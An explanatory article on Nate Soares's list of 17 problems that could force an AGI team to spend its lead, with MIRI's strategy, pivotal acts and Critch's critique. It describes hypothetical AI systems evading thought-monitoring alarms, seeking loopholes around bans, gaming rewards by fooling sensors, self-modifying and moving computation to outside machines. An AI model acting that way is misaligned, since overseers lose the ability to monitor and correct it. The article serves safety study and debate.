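# Nate Soares's "Brainstorm of things that could force an AI team to burn their lead"

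## What is Soares's list, and what situation does it imagine?

"Brainstorm of things that could force an AI team to burn their lead" is a list of 17 technical problems. The AI safety researcher Nate Soares wrote it in July 2017 and published it on 24 July 2022 on LessWrong, a forum where much of the debate about risks from advanced AI takes place. Each entry describes a problem that the developers of a very capable AI system might discover late in the project, and that would force them to stop and rebuild large parts of the system. Soares expects the first teams to run into many such problems and to need months to fix them.

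Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that can learn and reason across domains about as broadly as people do. Alignment is the work of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers intend, reliably enough to be safe. (The Wikipedia article *Nate Soares* credits a paper he co-authored in 2014 with introducing the term "AI alignment".) A project's lead is how far ahead it is, in time, of the next project able to build the same system. If one team could finish an AGI this January and its closest rival could finish next January, the lead is a year. A team burns its lead when it uses up that time, here on redesigning, recoding or retraining a system that turned out to be unsafe. Ten months of repairs would reduce the one-year lead to two months.

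### Where the list came from

Soares, a former Google engineer, became executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in June 2015, as he announced on the Effective Altruism Forum that month. MIRI is a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that studies how advanced AI could go catastrophically wrong. He is now its president and a co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). He is pessimistic even compared with others in the field. Gioino (2026), in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade*, reports that he has stopped saving for retirement and thinks it more likely than not that humanity has less than ten years left.

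Soares wrote the list at the request of Nick Beckstead, then a program officer at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Beckstead described his job that autumn to Wiblin (2017), in *Nick Beckstead on how to spend billions of dollars preventing human extinction*. He spent most of his time on grants in biology and grants for the effective altruism community (people who try to work out how to do the most good), including the part of it concerned with human extinction.

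Beckstead already knew MIRI's work well. He had been the primary investigator for a $500,000 grant that Open Philanthropy made to MIRI in 2016 despite "strong reservations" about its research. Open Philanthropy's technical advisers agreed that MIRI's main, highly theoretical programme was especially unlikely to help if transformative AI arrived within 20 years through deep learning, the training of large neural networks. But Open Philanthropy also saw a benefit in some people concentrating on how standard approaches could go wrong, and thought MIRI might be especially good at that. Its next grant to MIRI was $3.75 million over three years, although *Machine Intelligence Research Institute general support 2017* (2017) still records scepticism about the value of the research.

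Soares says only that the list came out of a conversation he and Beckstead were having at the time. He does not connect it with either grant, so it may not have been part of that argument between a doubtful funder and its grantee.

The text stayed unpublished for five years. In 2022 Soares edited it very lightly with his MIRI colleague Rob Bensinger and added a preface. It is the seventh of 23 entries in *2022 MIRI Alignment Discussion*, a series of write-ups and conversations released that year (MIRI 2022). The list shows what Soares thought in 2017, while the preface gives his 2022 view of the list, which differs in important ways.

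### The DeepAI scenario

Soares sets his problems in an imaginary group called DeepAI, which has pushed to get an AGI as fast as it reasonably could. He stipulates a few things about its position:

- DeepAI more or less understands how to build a system that is very good at general learning and at reasoning across domains.
- If it recklessly pursued capability and nothing else, it could have the system "recursively self-improving within a year". Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which an AI system improves its own design, and the improved version is then better at making the next improvement. DeepAI believes it could do this, and Soares specifies that it is right.
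- The system it has today is no superintelligence (a system far beyond the best human minds) and lacks the resources to be dangerous in its own right.

Soares imagines a moment when DeepAI could leave its present system running over the weekend without disaster. The system would become dangerous if the team developed it further in ways it already knows, but the team still has the chance to make it safe first.

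He also specifies, "for the sake of concreteness", that DeepAI built the system by extending the AI techniques of the day. It used neural networks, which are large webs of simple calculations with numerical settings that training adjusts. It relied heavily on reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. It also did a lot of end-to-end training, which means it trained the whole system at once on its final performance, without designing the internal parts by hand.

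Speech recognition is a simple example of that last technique. Engineers can build one module that picks out sounds, another that assembles sounds into words and a third that judges which sentences are plausible, and test each separately. Or they can train a single network to turn recordings into text. The single network may well perform better, but nobody planned how it works inside, so if it makes an odd mistake, there may be no separate module to inspect.

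DeepAI is in this second position with a far more capable system. It understands the procedure that produces the system and has much less understanding of what the procedure produced. Most of the 17 problems grow out of that gap. (This is also close to the situation in which Open Philanthropy's advisers had expected MIRI's theoretical work to be of least use, so nobody can dismiss the list on the ground that it presupposes some exotic design that MIRI would have preferred.)

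Soares asks what DeepAI might discover about its system that would force it to stop and redesign, recode or retrain large parts of the system.

The wording assumes a fairly competent and careful team. In Soares's cases, the developers check for a fault, find it, and take it seriously, and correcting it then uses up a chunk of time. His claim is about that lost time. He notes at the end that he is not warning that people might forget to check and end the world as a result. The objection that any responsible company would test its system thoroughly therefore doesn't contradict his claim.

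None of the 17 entries involves a company losing its advantage because a spy copies its code, key staff leave for a competitor, or a government steps in. DeepAI has no named rivals, and Soares does not say how large its lead is. The year in the scenario is the time a reckless DeepAI would need to reach self-improvement, not the lead of more than a year that MIRI hoped a careful project would have. The entry that comes closest to involving outsiders describes a system that hostile people can easily trick or blackmail, and even there the team spends the lost months hardening the system. Rivals matter to the wider argument only because they determine how serious it is to lose a month.

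Soares's list also leaves out the easy temptations that a team must resist and the difficulty of finding any workable plan for using the finished system. He says a full list of reasons why alignment is hard would have to cover both.

### How much weight each entry can bear

In a short note above the entries, Soares calls them "highly disjunctive", meaning that his argument does not need all of them, or any particular one, to come true. He tells them as vivid little stories to get the point across, but grants that "each specific detail is burdensome", since every added detail makes a story less likely to happen exactly as told. He means each story to stand for a broader class of failures. He also says that the list does not feel complete to him and that he finds some entries more plausible than others.

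The list's disjunctive form matters because a team may be likely to meet at least one of the problems even if each is unlikely. Soares gives no probabilities, but suppose each of the 17 problems had an independent one-in-ten chance of turning up. A team would then have about a 17% chance (0.9^17) of avoiding them all and about an 83% chance of meeting at least one.

The assumption of independence is certainly wrong, though. Many of the problems arise because nobody can read the system's internal workings. A team that learned to do so might avoid a good part of the list, so the chance of avoiding every problem is higher than 17% if the one-in-ten figures hold. But a team that meets one of these problems is also more likely to meet several. The strength of the argument therefore depends on how many separate causes the 17 entries have.

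### The preface of 2022

Soares opens the published version by telling readers not to make too much of the list. In hindsight, it strikes him as narrow and obviously the work of one person writing down the first things that came to mind on a particular day. He worries that people will mistake this small cluster for a large share of the ways an AGI team could lose its lead.

Soares thinks this kind of misreading explains how people come to have "really weird pictures of MIRI beliefs". Someone asks him for examples, and he gives three similar ones because he is bad at inventing varied ones on the spot. He hopes the listener will see the wider range of possibilities they came from. Instead, the listener decides that he is fixated on one narrow part of that range, and infers that he must hold other strange beliefs that rule out the rest.

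Soares was still correcting the same impression on 27 July, three days after the list appeared. In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, posted under his forum name, So8res (2022), he complained that some people thought he saw catastrophe as a narrow range of outcomes that humanity would reach only through bad luck. He believes that most possible outcomes are catastrophic and that few lead to survival. He put the chance of ruin within our lifetimes above 90%.

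Listeners may not be wholly to blame for the mistake, since the list offers 17 colourful stories and only one short note on how to read them. Open Philanthropy had complained in 2016 that MIRI "often communicates in relatively idiosyncratic and undiplomatic ways". But the warning matters when assessing the list, because showing that one entry is far-fetched, or that AI developers have since found a way round it, does little to weaken a claim about the whole class.

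In the preface, Soares also fears that the list lacks a loud enough disclaimer that the real issue is "earlier and more embarrassing" than anything in it. He expects the developers to have a big pile of tensors (the arrays of numbers that make up a neural network) and some improvised interpretability tools, which try to read what a network is computing from its internal activity. The tools will show the team flashes of the system's shallower thoughts, and those thoughts will amount to "yep, I'm trying to kill all humans". The team will be unable to do anything about it, because it will lack the mastery of the system's thinking needed to change it and won't know what to change it to. A reader of the list could instead come away imagining an AI that is mostly easy to align and has only, say, the second, fourth and seventh problems.

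Soares thinks the team can't solve this by training the thought away. Training needs a signal that separates good behaviour from bad, and the team's only signal is the reading from its tool. If the team penalises the system whenever the tool shows a murderous thought, the system can lower the penalty either by no longer having the thought or by having it in a form or place the tool doesn't detect. Training rewards both equally, so the team may end up with a system that still plans to kill everyone and a tool that can no longer detect the plan.

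The 2022 preface fits poorly with the 2017 list it introduces. The entries mostly describe faults that a known kind of work would fix, such as several months of restructuring the code or a long retraining run. The team in the preface has no such remedy. If Soares was right in 2022, the list is somewhat optimistic, and its "many months" is closer to a minimum than to an estimate. But he asserts the team's helplessness more than he argues for it. It is an empirical question how well developers will be able to read and alter a system's thoughts by the time it is dangerous, and later research can help answer it.

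### "I can just code X"

Soares calls the list an exercise, meant to convey that whichever part of the problem one examines closely, a plan can fail in many ways at once. He says every programmer knows the difference between thinking "I can just code X" and finding out how subtle it is to get X right.

An appointment reminder is an everyday example of a program that is harder to write than it seems. Storing a time, comparing it with the clock and ringing a bell sounds like an afternoon's work. But the program also has to handle a user who flies to another time zone, a night when the clocks go back and half past one happens twice, and a yearly reminder set on 29 February. These problems are simple, and a programmer could have thought of any of them beforehand. Few people think of all of them, because the one-sentence plan already seems complete.

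Plans for making AI safe are often one sentence long. The first entry starts from one such plan, installing alarms that go off when the system thinks a forbidden kind of thought, and gives reasons why the team might be unable to tell which thoughts are forbidden. The other entries treat other sensible-sounding plans in much the same way. Soares mainly wants readers to stop assuming that a plan will work just because they haven't yet thought of an obstacle. He cares less about whether they remember the particular obstacles he lists.

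People who protect computers use the term "security mindset" for this habit of looking for ways one's own plan could fail before something else finds them. Someone with this mindset who tests a lock checks that the key opens it, but also inspects the hinges and asks who cut the key. In computer security the usual reason for such suspicion is a human attacker, and most of Soares's entries don't involve one. The habit still applies because a powerful training process also searches through enormous numbers of possibilities, and it can settle on one that technically satisfies a safety measure but defeats its purpose, as with the penalised thoughts.

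A list suits this way of thinking better than a single argument, since people place their hopes in different plans. Soares's MIRI colleague Yudkowsky (2022) writes in *AGI Ruin*, published seven weeks earlier in the same series, that readers have different ideas of why AGI would be survivable, and each wants a different objection answered first. After several failed attempts at a well-organised piece, he settled for "a poorly organized list of individual rants".

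A brainstorm has an obvious weakness as evidence, though. An inventive engineer could think of 17 ways for almost any bridge to fall down, even though most bridges stand. Soares can fairly claim from the exercise that confidence in a simple safety plan is premature until someone has worked through the obstacles. To show that a real team would lose many months, one has to assess how hard each obstacle would be to remove.

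## Which problems does it list, and why would each cost months?

Soares labels his entries (a) to (q). They overlap a good deal, and several later ones refer back to earlier difficulties, so it is easier to group them by what the team is trying to do than to take them in order.

### Seeing inside the system

In entry (a), the developers want alarms that go off when the system thinks a forbidden kind of thought. Suppose they forbid thoughts about deceiving the operators. An alarm has to collect some record of what the system is thinking, pick out the thoughts about deception, and do both quickly enough to keep up with the system.

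Even collecting the record may be a problem. If a thought arises from interactions between many scattered parts, the team has no single place to attach the alarm and must redesign the system extensively to bring the pieces together. A system with more centralised thoughts may still lack code for exposing them.

Once the team has a record of the system's thoughts, the programmers may need quite some time to work out what they mean. The format may also be too convoluted for a simple automatic classifier. Soares compares this with the AI of 2017, which could judge the sentiment of a science paper but couldn't follow its content. The system may even control its own internal language and change it too fast for the tools to track, and any attempt to slow the change may cripple the system. Even if the team solves these problems, live checks may slow the system intolerably until somebody refactors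 the code (reorganises it without changing what it does).

These obstacles would take very different amounts of time to overcome. An experienced engineer can estimate how long a refactoring will take, but nobody can predict when they will discover what an unfamiliar representation means.

In entry (h), the programmers want to measure how much effort the system puts into each of its internal subgoals. This could reveal, for instance, that a system planning a factory uses a tenth of its computation to study its operators. But they have to find the subgoals before they can measure them, which raises the same difficulties as (a).

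In (k), the team has spent a lot of time deciphering thoughts one by one and decides to make the whole system more transparent. It may also need to make the system easier to debug. An engineer adds a basic alarm to the part that suggests thoughts, and some distant part fails because it relied on the old behaviour. After enough of these failures, the team can separate the modules by hand and give up on end-to-end training, or it can retrain the system to produce more separable parts. Soares expects either to take many months.

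### Restricting what it thinks about and how hard it optimises

Entry (b) is about blocking a whole domain of reasoning, either for safety or because irrelevant reasoning confuses the system. Soares expects simple attempts to run into the nearest unblocked strategy problem. In the example from *Nearest unblocked strategy*, designers tell an AI to make people happy and then forbid it to administer heroin. The AI is still searching for whatever scores highest on its measure of happiness, so it is likely to settle on another chemical or trick with almost the same effect. When the designers forbid that too, it moves to the next closest option.

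According to the article, the problem is foreseeable when a system searches for whatever satisfies some criterion, the domain is too rich for anyone to describe all the neighbouring options, and the designers haven't managed to give the system a complete account of what they value. Tic-tac-toe is too simple to meet the second condition, so a ban on the centre square works because anyone can check that none of the other eight squares is a near-copy of it. Tax law is rich enough that people who lose one loophole often find another close by.

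DeepAI might respond with a more sophisticated block, but this could block too much. Soares's example is a system that must not think about ways to deceive humans and so loses its ability to ask the programmers clarifying questions. He doesn't explain the connection, but one possible explanation is that to ask a useful question, the system has to work out what the programmer believes and how the programmer might misunderstand, and a deceiver needs the same knowledge.

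In his last and oddest version, the team stops the system from thinking too hard about geopolitics and finds that it can no longer think at all. Much later, the team learns that one part of the system was managing a crucial internal resource by having another part consider hypothetical geopolitical questions. *Nearest unblocked strategy* recommends the opposite approach, which is to allow the system only categories of action that people have actively approved. Soares anticipates this too, noting that nobody designed DeepAI's system to accept a list of permitted domains either.

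Entry (g) is about removing "argmaxing", where part of the system pushes a quantity as high as it can. Soares's example is a component that optimises memory efficiency as hard as possible. Such a component might well delete records that a safety monitor needs. The team has trouble finding all the places where this happens, and adding a limit in one place breaks a distant part of the system. Entry (i) extends this to any other safety feature the team might want to add late, such as limits on the system's impact on the world or tripwires that reveal dangerous behaviour.

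### Giving it the intended goal

In entry (c), the longest, the team realises that the system's internal objectives differ from the team's. The team wants to redirect the system towards building a nanofabricator, a machine that can assemble objects on a molecular scale. Training has given the system the knowledge and skill for ambitious projects, but the programmers can set its objectives only through rewards. They can't just type the request, as a chatbot user would today.

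Reward training works best when partial success earns partial reward. A robot learning to walk can get a little reward for standing up, more for one step and more still for two, and it can try millions of times. There are few examples of things that are almost nanofabricators, and nobody can generate large amounts of data on them, so the team can't reward partial progress toward one in the same way, which Soares considers a showstopper.

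The team could instead look for the concept of a nanofabricator inside the system's own model of the world and make that the goal. This takes several steps, each of which can fail:

1. The programmers need an interface for searching the system's concepts, and building one requires refactoring and some redesign.
2. They have to pick the right concept. If the internal language is opaque, they may keep choosing something that is not quite a nanofabricator, and the system goes off in the wrong direction each time.
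3. The concept has to stay put while they work, but the internal language may be changing constantly.
4. They have to connect the concept to whatever drives the system's behaviour. It may have no central procedure that pursues goals, only a large collection of processes that together produce high rewards.

Soares illustrates the last step with two subsystems, X and Z. X always puts its output in location Y, and Z looks there only because doing so helped while both were serving the reward. When the team gives the system a different goal, Z stops looking in Y and the connection breaks. The team has to find and repair many such connections. The system may also be bad at learning the boundaries of human concepts, in which case it needs significant retraining before it can represent the goal.

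Yudkowsky makes a more general version of the argument in *AGI Ruin*. He holds that there is no known way to use rewards and sensory inputs to aim a system at things in the world rather than at fairly shallow functions of those inputs and rewards. If DeepAI rewards its system whenever a camera shows a working nanofabricator, the system can earn the reward by building one or by fooling the camera. He grants that a system could come to care about something in the world by accident, as humans partly did, but DeepAI needs to choose what the system cares about.

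In (d), the team tries to avoid this problem by having the system ask humans questions at key moments. The system wasn't built to do this, and it asks far too many questions or far too few. It may understand too little human psychology to ask the right ones, or generalise so poorly from the answers that it learns less than the humans think. Making it smarter would help, but a system that capable might be unsafe. It may also have to translate subtle questions into ones that people can answer sensibly. Soares thinks that step alone could take many months, because the programmers must first understand the questions themselves.

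Entries (e) and (f) describe opposite problems, so a single system is unlikely to need both changes. In (e), the system pursues goals at every level, and the developers want one that chooses each step because its overseers would approve of it. In (f), the system is a mess, and the developers want one in which every computation serves a known purpose, with another system checking this. Both changes require slow refactoring, and Soares wonders whether the first is possible.

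### Defects that appear as the system grows or goes to work

Some faults are already part of the design but become serious only later. In (j), the team finds that the system's internal workings create an unnecessary tradeoff between having accurate beliefs about some subject and pursuing some goal well. People have similar problems, as when a job candidate interviews worse after learning how many others applied.

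Entry (l) collects faults that appear when the team makes the system more capable. One concerns the sentence "If this sentence is true, then Santa Claus exists." Suppose the sentence is true. Then what it states holds, so Santa Claus exists. This shows that if the sentence is true, Santa Claus exists, which is exactly what the sentence states. The sentence is therefore true, and Santa Claus exists. The same argument works for any conclusion. Logicians design formal systems to block it, but an AI with improvised reasoning habits could find such loops and use them to convince itself of anything.

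The other examples in (l) involve the system's motives and the balance among its parts. The system may have a basic drive, comparable to human hunger, to use its memory chips efficiently, and this may distort its advice about the outside world. Its habit of creating small internal goals for scheduling may grow into creating goals for large-scale self-modification. It may find strong reasons to move some of its computation onto outside machines. If it allocates credit through an internal market, a few groups of processes may accumulate most of the "wealth" and clog the system.

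In (m), the system has a human-like cognitive bias bad enough to make it unusable. Soares's example is sour grapes, where the system lowers its estimate of how good success would be whenever it learns that a goal is difficult. In a cleanly designed system, an engineer could repair the part that handles values without changing the part that handles probabilities, but end-to-end training has mixed the two.

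In entry (n), the team hopes to have the system repair itself, but the system can do so only if it is free to modify itself without restriction. The changes are too large, too fast or too opaque for humans to review, so the team has to redesign the system to make limited repairs possible. In (o), the team discovers flaws in some of the system's most basic concepts while preparing it for a pivotal action (one meant to stop anyone else from causing an AI catastrophe). Correcting them means revising everything the system built on them, which takes a lot of retraining.

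### Fitness for deployment

The last two entries depend on the team's plan. In (p), the plan exposes the system to people who may try to seize control of it or shut it down, and the team finds that the system is easy to trick, blackmail or confuse into revealing its secrets. Hardening it takes many months. In (q), the plan requires something like deep psychological modelling of humans, which the programmers decide is unsafe or impossible in the time available, so they choose another pivotal act and rebuild parts of the system to suit it.

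### Why a repair could take so long

Soares gives no data on how long any of these repairs would take. He relies on his general experience with software, and after the list he briefly explains why finding a fault isn't enough to fix it.

One reason is that the quick fix is often the wrong one. In software, removing a symptom is usually much easier than removing its cause. A team that keeps removing whatever sets off its alarms will eventually have an unsafe system that no longer sets them off. *AGI Ruin* adds that a patched problem may come back once the system becomes more intelligent. A careful team therefore has to choose the slower fix even when a faster one appears to work.

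Another reason is the system's size. Soares notes that adding a feature to Twitter is far harder than adding one to a minimal copy that somebody wrote in an afternoon. The copy has few other parts to disturb. A safety technique that works on a small experimental model may likewise take a long time to fit into a nearly finished AGI without breaking anything. Research done in advance would help but wouldn't remove this delay.

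Soares also compares an AGI's internals with the code of a space probe. His impression is that in most catastrophic bugs in the space industry, a normally reliable module produces a wrong output that looks valid, rather than crashing, and the error spreads to other modules. This can be checked against *Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance*, in which Prokop and her NASA colleagues collected 55 incidents from 1962 to 2023, about 90% of them in aerospace. The software produced wrong output in 85% of the incidents and stopped or lagged badly in 15%. Restarting the computer would have helped in about 7%.

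This supports Soares on crashes. It doesn't establish his account of how the errors spread. The Mars Climate Orbiter, lost in 1999 because of a confusion between metric and imperial units, is a good example of a valid-looking number that meant something else to its recipient. But Prokop doesn't count errors passed between modules. She does find that 40% of the incidents involved code that nobody had written, often for a situation that nobody had anticipated. When F-22 fighters first crossed the International Date Line in 2007, their computers crashed. That sort of omission fits Soares's wider argument about unexpected subtleties better than it fits his remark about modules. (His comparison also assumes that early AGIs will divide their work between internal modules, and a network trained end to end may not have boundaries that an engineer could inspect.)

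### Can AI developers work like spacecraft engineers?

If an AGI is like a space probe, developers might avoid the lost months by using the methods that make space probes work. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI has argued for something close to this. In 2021 he said that rejecting other fields' safety practices wholesale was one of the dumbest mistakes that people worried about AI catastrophe had made. In 2022 he proposed hundreds of pages of specifications, with specific behaviours and acceptable error rates for each application.

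Steven Byrnes, an AGI safety researcher, answers him in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* Byrnes was a physicist at an engineering firm where colleagues built missile guidance systems and a sensor package for the Parker Solar Probe. He says engineers on such projects know exactly what the device should do and in what conditions, and have a model that predicts its performance from the properties of its components. They also run tests that produce a lot of data, which they compare with the model to find out what they have missed.

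Byrnes thinks that AGI fails the first requirement. Engineers can specify that a sensor must report a quantity every few milliseconds within a certain error, but nobody could have given Jeff Bezos a specification in 1994 for building a cloud computing business, because the idea didn't exist yet. An AGI would be valuable because it could do that kind of work. A long list of prohibitions wouldn't help much, because a system that obeys only the letter of the list will find loopholes. If a system reliably obeyed the spirit of the list, "Don't do bad things" would be enough.

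Yet Byrnes considers these practices the bare minimum. The solar probe's sensors had to work on their first visit to the sun, and an AGI has to behave well the first time it has a real opportunity to take power. One commenter objects that engineers could still make AI very reliable at narrow tasks, and that this would be a useful part of the solution. Byrnes replies that a car tested on a warm, dry indoor track may fail at high speed in cold rain. To trust a system in conditions they can't test, engineers need to understand why it works. He doesn't know how to get that understanding for AGI.

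If he is right, Soares's comparison with spacecraft engineering may be too optimistic. Spacecraft engineers start with a specification and a design they understand, whereas DeepAI would be looking for both after training the system. It might need to start almost from scratch, so "many months" could be too low an estimate.

### How much does "disjunctive" prove?

The strength of a disjunctive list depends on whether its problems have separate causes. As an invented example, suppose a team faces ten possible problems, each with a 15% chance of causing a three-month delay, and fixes them one after another. The average delay is 10 × 0.15 × 3 = 4.5 months, and a delay of a year or more requires at least four problems.

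| Relationship between the problems | Average loss | Chance of at least one | Chance of losing a year or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 4.5 months | about 80% | about 5% |
| Partly shared cause | 4.5 months | about 55% | about 18% |
| One cause behind all ten | 4.5 months | 15% | 15% |

In the middle row, one system in four is opaque. Each problem has a 45% chance of occurring in an opaque system and a 5% chance in any other.

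When the problems share causes, a team is more likely to avoid all of them, but the average loss stays the same and a very large loss becomes at least three times as likely. A very large loss is the main concern for a team with a lead of about a year.

Many of Soares's entries share causes. More than half involve internals that are opaque or tangled, and (k) explicitly generalises from earlier entries. Others, such as the unworkable plan in (q), are more separate. Problems that share a cause may also share a fix. If one three-month repair fixed all ten problems in the bottom row, the team would lose at most three months, and less than half a month on average.

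Engineers have learned not to assume that redundant systems fail independently. Ashmore, Hadley and Sharp describe the loss of the Ariane 5 rocket, which carried two guidance units with identical hardware and software. The active unit shut down after a numerical overflow, and the backup had just shut down for the same reason. Separately written programs don't fully solve this. Prokop cites an experiment by Brilliant, Knight and Leveson in which different versions of a program, written from the same specification, failed together much more often than expected by chance.

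### Why a long list of stories can mislead

Lists like this one can make a danger seem larger than it is. The details that make Soares's stories less probable can also make them more convincing, as *Burdensome details* points out. Dividing a danger into parts has a similar effect: *Support Theory* (Tversky and Koehler, 1994) reports that people judge a hypothesis more probable when someone spells out its components. A reader who sees opacity in ten stories may count it as ten separate dangers.

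But a list can also make people forget what it omits. In an experiment reported in *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980), people saw a diagram of reasons why a car might fail to start and estimated how often each was to blame. Those who saw the full diagram attributed 7.8% of failures to "all other problems". Another group, whose diagram left out the starter, the ignition and mischief, should have put 46.8% there but put only twice the first group's figure. In a second study, people who saw a shortened diagram also judged it less likely that the car would fail to start at all. Professional mechanics with about 15 years' experience were almost as insensitive to the omissions.

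## Why would losing a lead of about a year matter?

Soares believes a ten-month delay in an AGI project could end in catastrophe for everyone, because a less careful project might finish in the meantime. His list doesn't establish this claim, which rests on an account of how humanity could survive the invention of AGI that his institute published five months later.

### Working backwards from a good future

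MIRI (2017) gave this account in a fundraising appeal. Its method was to start from the outcome it wanted, ask how that outcome would most likely come about, and repeat the question until it reached something people could do today. Its eight steps condense to six:

1. The long-run future will go well only if humanity has a stable period in which to work out what a good future would be. People who rush to fix one vision in place will probably make catastrophic mistakes.
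2. That period can't start until the acute risk period ends. This is the time during which some project could cause a catastrophe with AGI and nothing reliably prevents it.
3. Ending it will probably take a new technology, and MIRI expects AGI to arrive before anything else that could do the job. The likeliest route is therefore an AGI that completes a small set of concrete science and engineering tasks.
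4. The AGI must be aligned, and it should have only the capabilities those tasks require, since additional ones make alignment substantially harder.
5. The project that builds it must be well run and far enough ahead to spend a lot of time on safety. Its developers must also know what problem each part of the system is solving and how the parts interact.
6. Developers will understand a system that well only if they have deliberately steered towards understandable designs.

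This describes what MIRI would be least surprised to see in a world where things had gone well. Some readers took it for MIRI's own plan to build an AGI, a misreading Bensinger corrects in *Two clarifications about “Strategic Background”*. The "minimal aligned AGI" MIRI wanted would have few capabilities and heavily over-engineered safety. Other readers misread the phrase as "minimally aligned AGI" and thought MIRI was telling developers to do as little safety work as they could get away with.

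One reader asked Bensinger whether a team that can't fully solve a problem, and expects it to appear only at a certain scale, could simply run the system below that scale. He replied that a team that has to rely heavily on this with its first AGI is probably in a really bad state, and that a good design should fail safely even if the system turns out much smarter than intended. So a team that finds one of Soares's faults can't avoid the months of repair by keeping the system small.

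The chain only partly supports the claim that a lead is necessary, because it describes the route to success that MIRI considers most likely. MIRI adds in a footnote that less likely routes also deserve resources. If governments could end the acute risk period by treaty, for example, it would matter much less which project was ahead.

The last step also creates a difficulty for DeepAI, the imaginary team in Soares's scenario. MIRI thought that with most designs, developers who left alignment until they had built the AGI would face "long, multi-year delays". DeepAI trained its system end to end and understands little of what is inside, so it seems likely to face such delays. A one-year lead would run out long before it finished the alignment work. The one-year figure makes more sense for a team that chose an understandable design early and still ran into a few of the problems on the list.

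### What the team would do with its AGI

MIRI researchers call the task in step 3 a pivotal act, which Yudkowsky defines as an action that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. The word "pivotal" originally covered catastrophes on that scale too. But researchers kept needing a word for the good events alone, and by late 2021 they used "pivotal" only for those that settle the matter or greatly improve the odds.

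The best-known example is an AGI that destroys the world's GPUs, the chips companies use to train AI systems. Yudkowsky offers it as an illustration, not a recommended plan. A less violent example is an AI that scans the brains of fifty researchers and runs the copies at 10,000 times normal speed. The copies would still have to solve alignment, but each would get about 27 years of thinking done in a day. An AI that only proved theorems would not qualify. It would advance mathematics and might help alignment research, but every other AGI project would carry on as before.

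Some people now use "pivotal act" for anything that delays AGI by a few years. Defenders of the strict meaning reply that a delay counts only if it comes with a plan for using the extra years to achieve lasting safety. Similarly, a team that is a year ahead but has no pivotal act in mind has only postponed the moment when somebody else builds an unsafe system.

How long that would take is uncertain. Bensinger (2023), in *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin*, counts AGI capable of scientific work as invented once a developer correctly recognises that it could build one within a year. That is roughly DeepAI's position. He thinks humanity is very likely to destroy itself within five years of that moment, and plausibly within three months or a year. With decades, he says, people could try approaches, fail, and build political support. He also allows for "some other way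 to pause", so even on his view a pivotal act is one of several ways to gain time.

### Why a year?

The one-year figure comes from Yudkowsky's *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects*, which he wrote in November 2017 for an AI researcher who had asked what a good project would look like. He expects any project to spend at least a year with an AGI that it can't yet align even for the minimal act that would stop others from destroying the world. During that time, someone could destroy the world immediately by removing the safeguards, trading transparency for capability and running the system at full power.

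A project therefore needs to be more than a year ahead of its less cautious competitors. If the nearest rival is just as careful, its arrival at the same awkward position does not end the leader's time, because it will stop there too.

Yudkowsky rates projects on each of his six dimensions. Three of them bear directly on the lead:

| Dimension | Token | Improving | Adequate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closure (keeping ideas unpublished) | Staff accept that some colleagues want secrecy | A closed group inside the project keeps its key ideas to itself | Everyone agrees with secrecy, and people learn only what they need |
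| Opsec (protection against theft) | Strangers can't wander through the building | The project encrypts its files and its closed group signs secrecy agreements | Major governments can't quietly steal the code without unusual effort |
| Resources | Funders and good researchers find the project credible | It can get a year or more ahead on a goal it concentrates on, unless DeepMind goes for the same goal | It can get two years ahead of anyone |

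The other three dimensions are trustworthy leadership, commitment to the common good, and the ability to invent deep new safety measures. Soares considers the last the biggest obstacle, because a project that lacks this ability has no clear instructions for acquiring it.

Soares expects a project to need about a year, which a one-year lead only just covers. Suppose a team is 12 months ahead and has planned 12 months of alignment work. If it finds one of the faults Soares lists and spends another four months on retraining, a careless rival will finish while the team still has four months to go. With a two-year lead, the same team would have eight months to spare.

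Yudkowsky doesn't derive the one-year figure from anything. He calls it part of his most likely scenario, and he couldn't have measured it because nobody had built an AGI. If the true figure were six months or three years, the argument for having a substantial lead would still hold, but the judgement about whether a particular project is far enough ahead would change.

### Leaks and theft

The wider argument also covers spies, which Soares's list leaves out. According to a comment on his post, the world can avoid catastrophe only if an AGI group is highly safety-conscious, has enough of an advantage in resources, including unpublished ideas, to hope for a lead of more than a year, and has enough closure and operational security to keep that lead.

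Theft is worse than ordinary competition because it can wipe out the lead overnight. During the awkward year, only the restraint of the people who hold the code keeps it from being lethal. Yudkowsky thinks that if several intelligence agencies obtained a copy, at least one government would misjudge the danger and each would fear the others. He also guesses that a leak of a careful project's key lessons could let someone build an unaligned AGI sooner and with a tenth of the labour.

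He therefore asks for guards, an isolated server room and screening like that for a security clearance. A project can't meet these requirements by merging with a more secure one, because the merger would bring unscreened people into the building. In 2021 he added that publishing earns researchers status and higher salaries but shortens the time left before AGI for everybody. If a company stops publishing only when AGI is visibly near, he expects almost all the prerequisites to be public already.

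Repairs and theft also make each other worse. If, for illustration, the chance of somebody stealing the code were 3% each month, extending the work from 12 months to 22 for repairs would raise the total chance of a theft from about 31% to about 49%. A team that burns ten months of its lead has less time before rivals catch up and must guard a dangerous system for longer.

### Should one AI company plan to stop all the others?

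In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022), the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch accepts much of this argument. He agrees that AGI could cause human extinction, and that if other projects continue after somebody builds a safe AGI, one of them will probably build an unsafe one. But he rejects the conclusion that the first team should use its AGI to shut the others down by force.

Part of his case is that the intention harms a company long before it has an AGI. The company has to hire people who will tolerate a hostile stance towards the rest of the world. Other institutions stop cooperating with it. As it grows, its staff begin to suspect one another of disloyalty to the plan. If it gets a powerful technology, it will feel pressure to act before competitors can defend themselves. If he is right that competitors who hear of the plan will fear an attack and race harder, the plan also shortens the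 lead it depends on.

Critch also thinks a company doesn't have to do everything itself. Before it reaches AGI, it will probably develop other surprising capabilities, which it can show to influential outsiders who doubted the danger and who can then help regulate the technology. He supports developing devices that could disable computer hardware in an emergency, as long as AGI companies aren't the ones planning to build them. In a sequel two months later, he called this approach a "pivotal process", in which several states and companies each carry out part of the change, for instance by designing such devices or installing them in their own territory.

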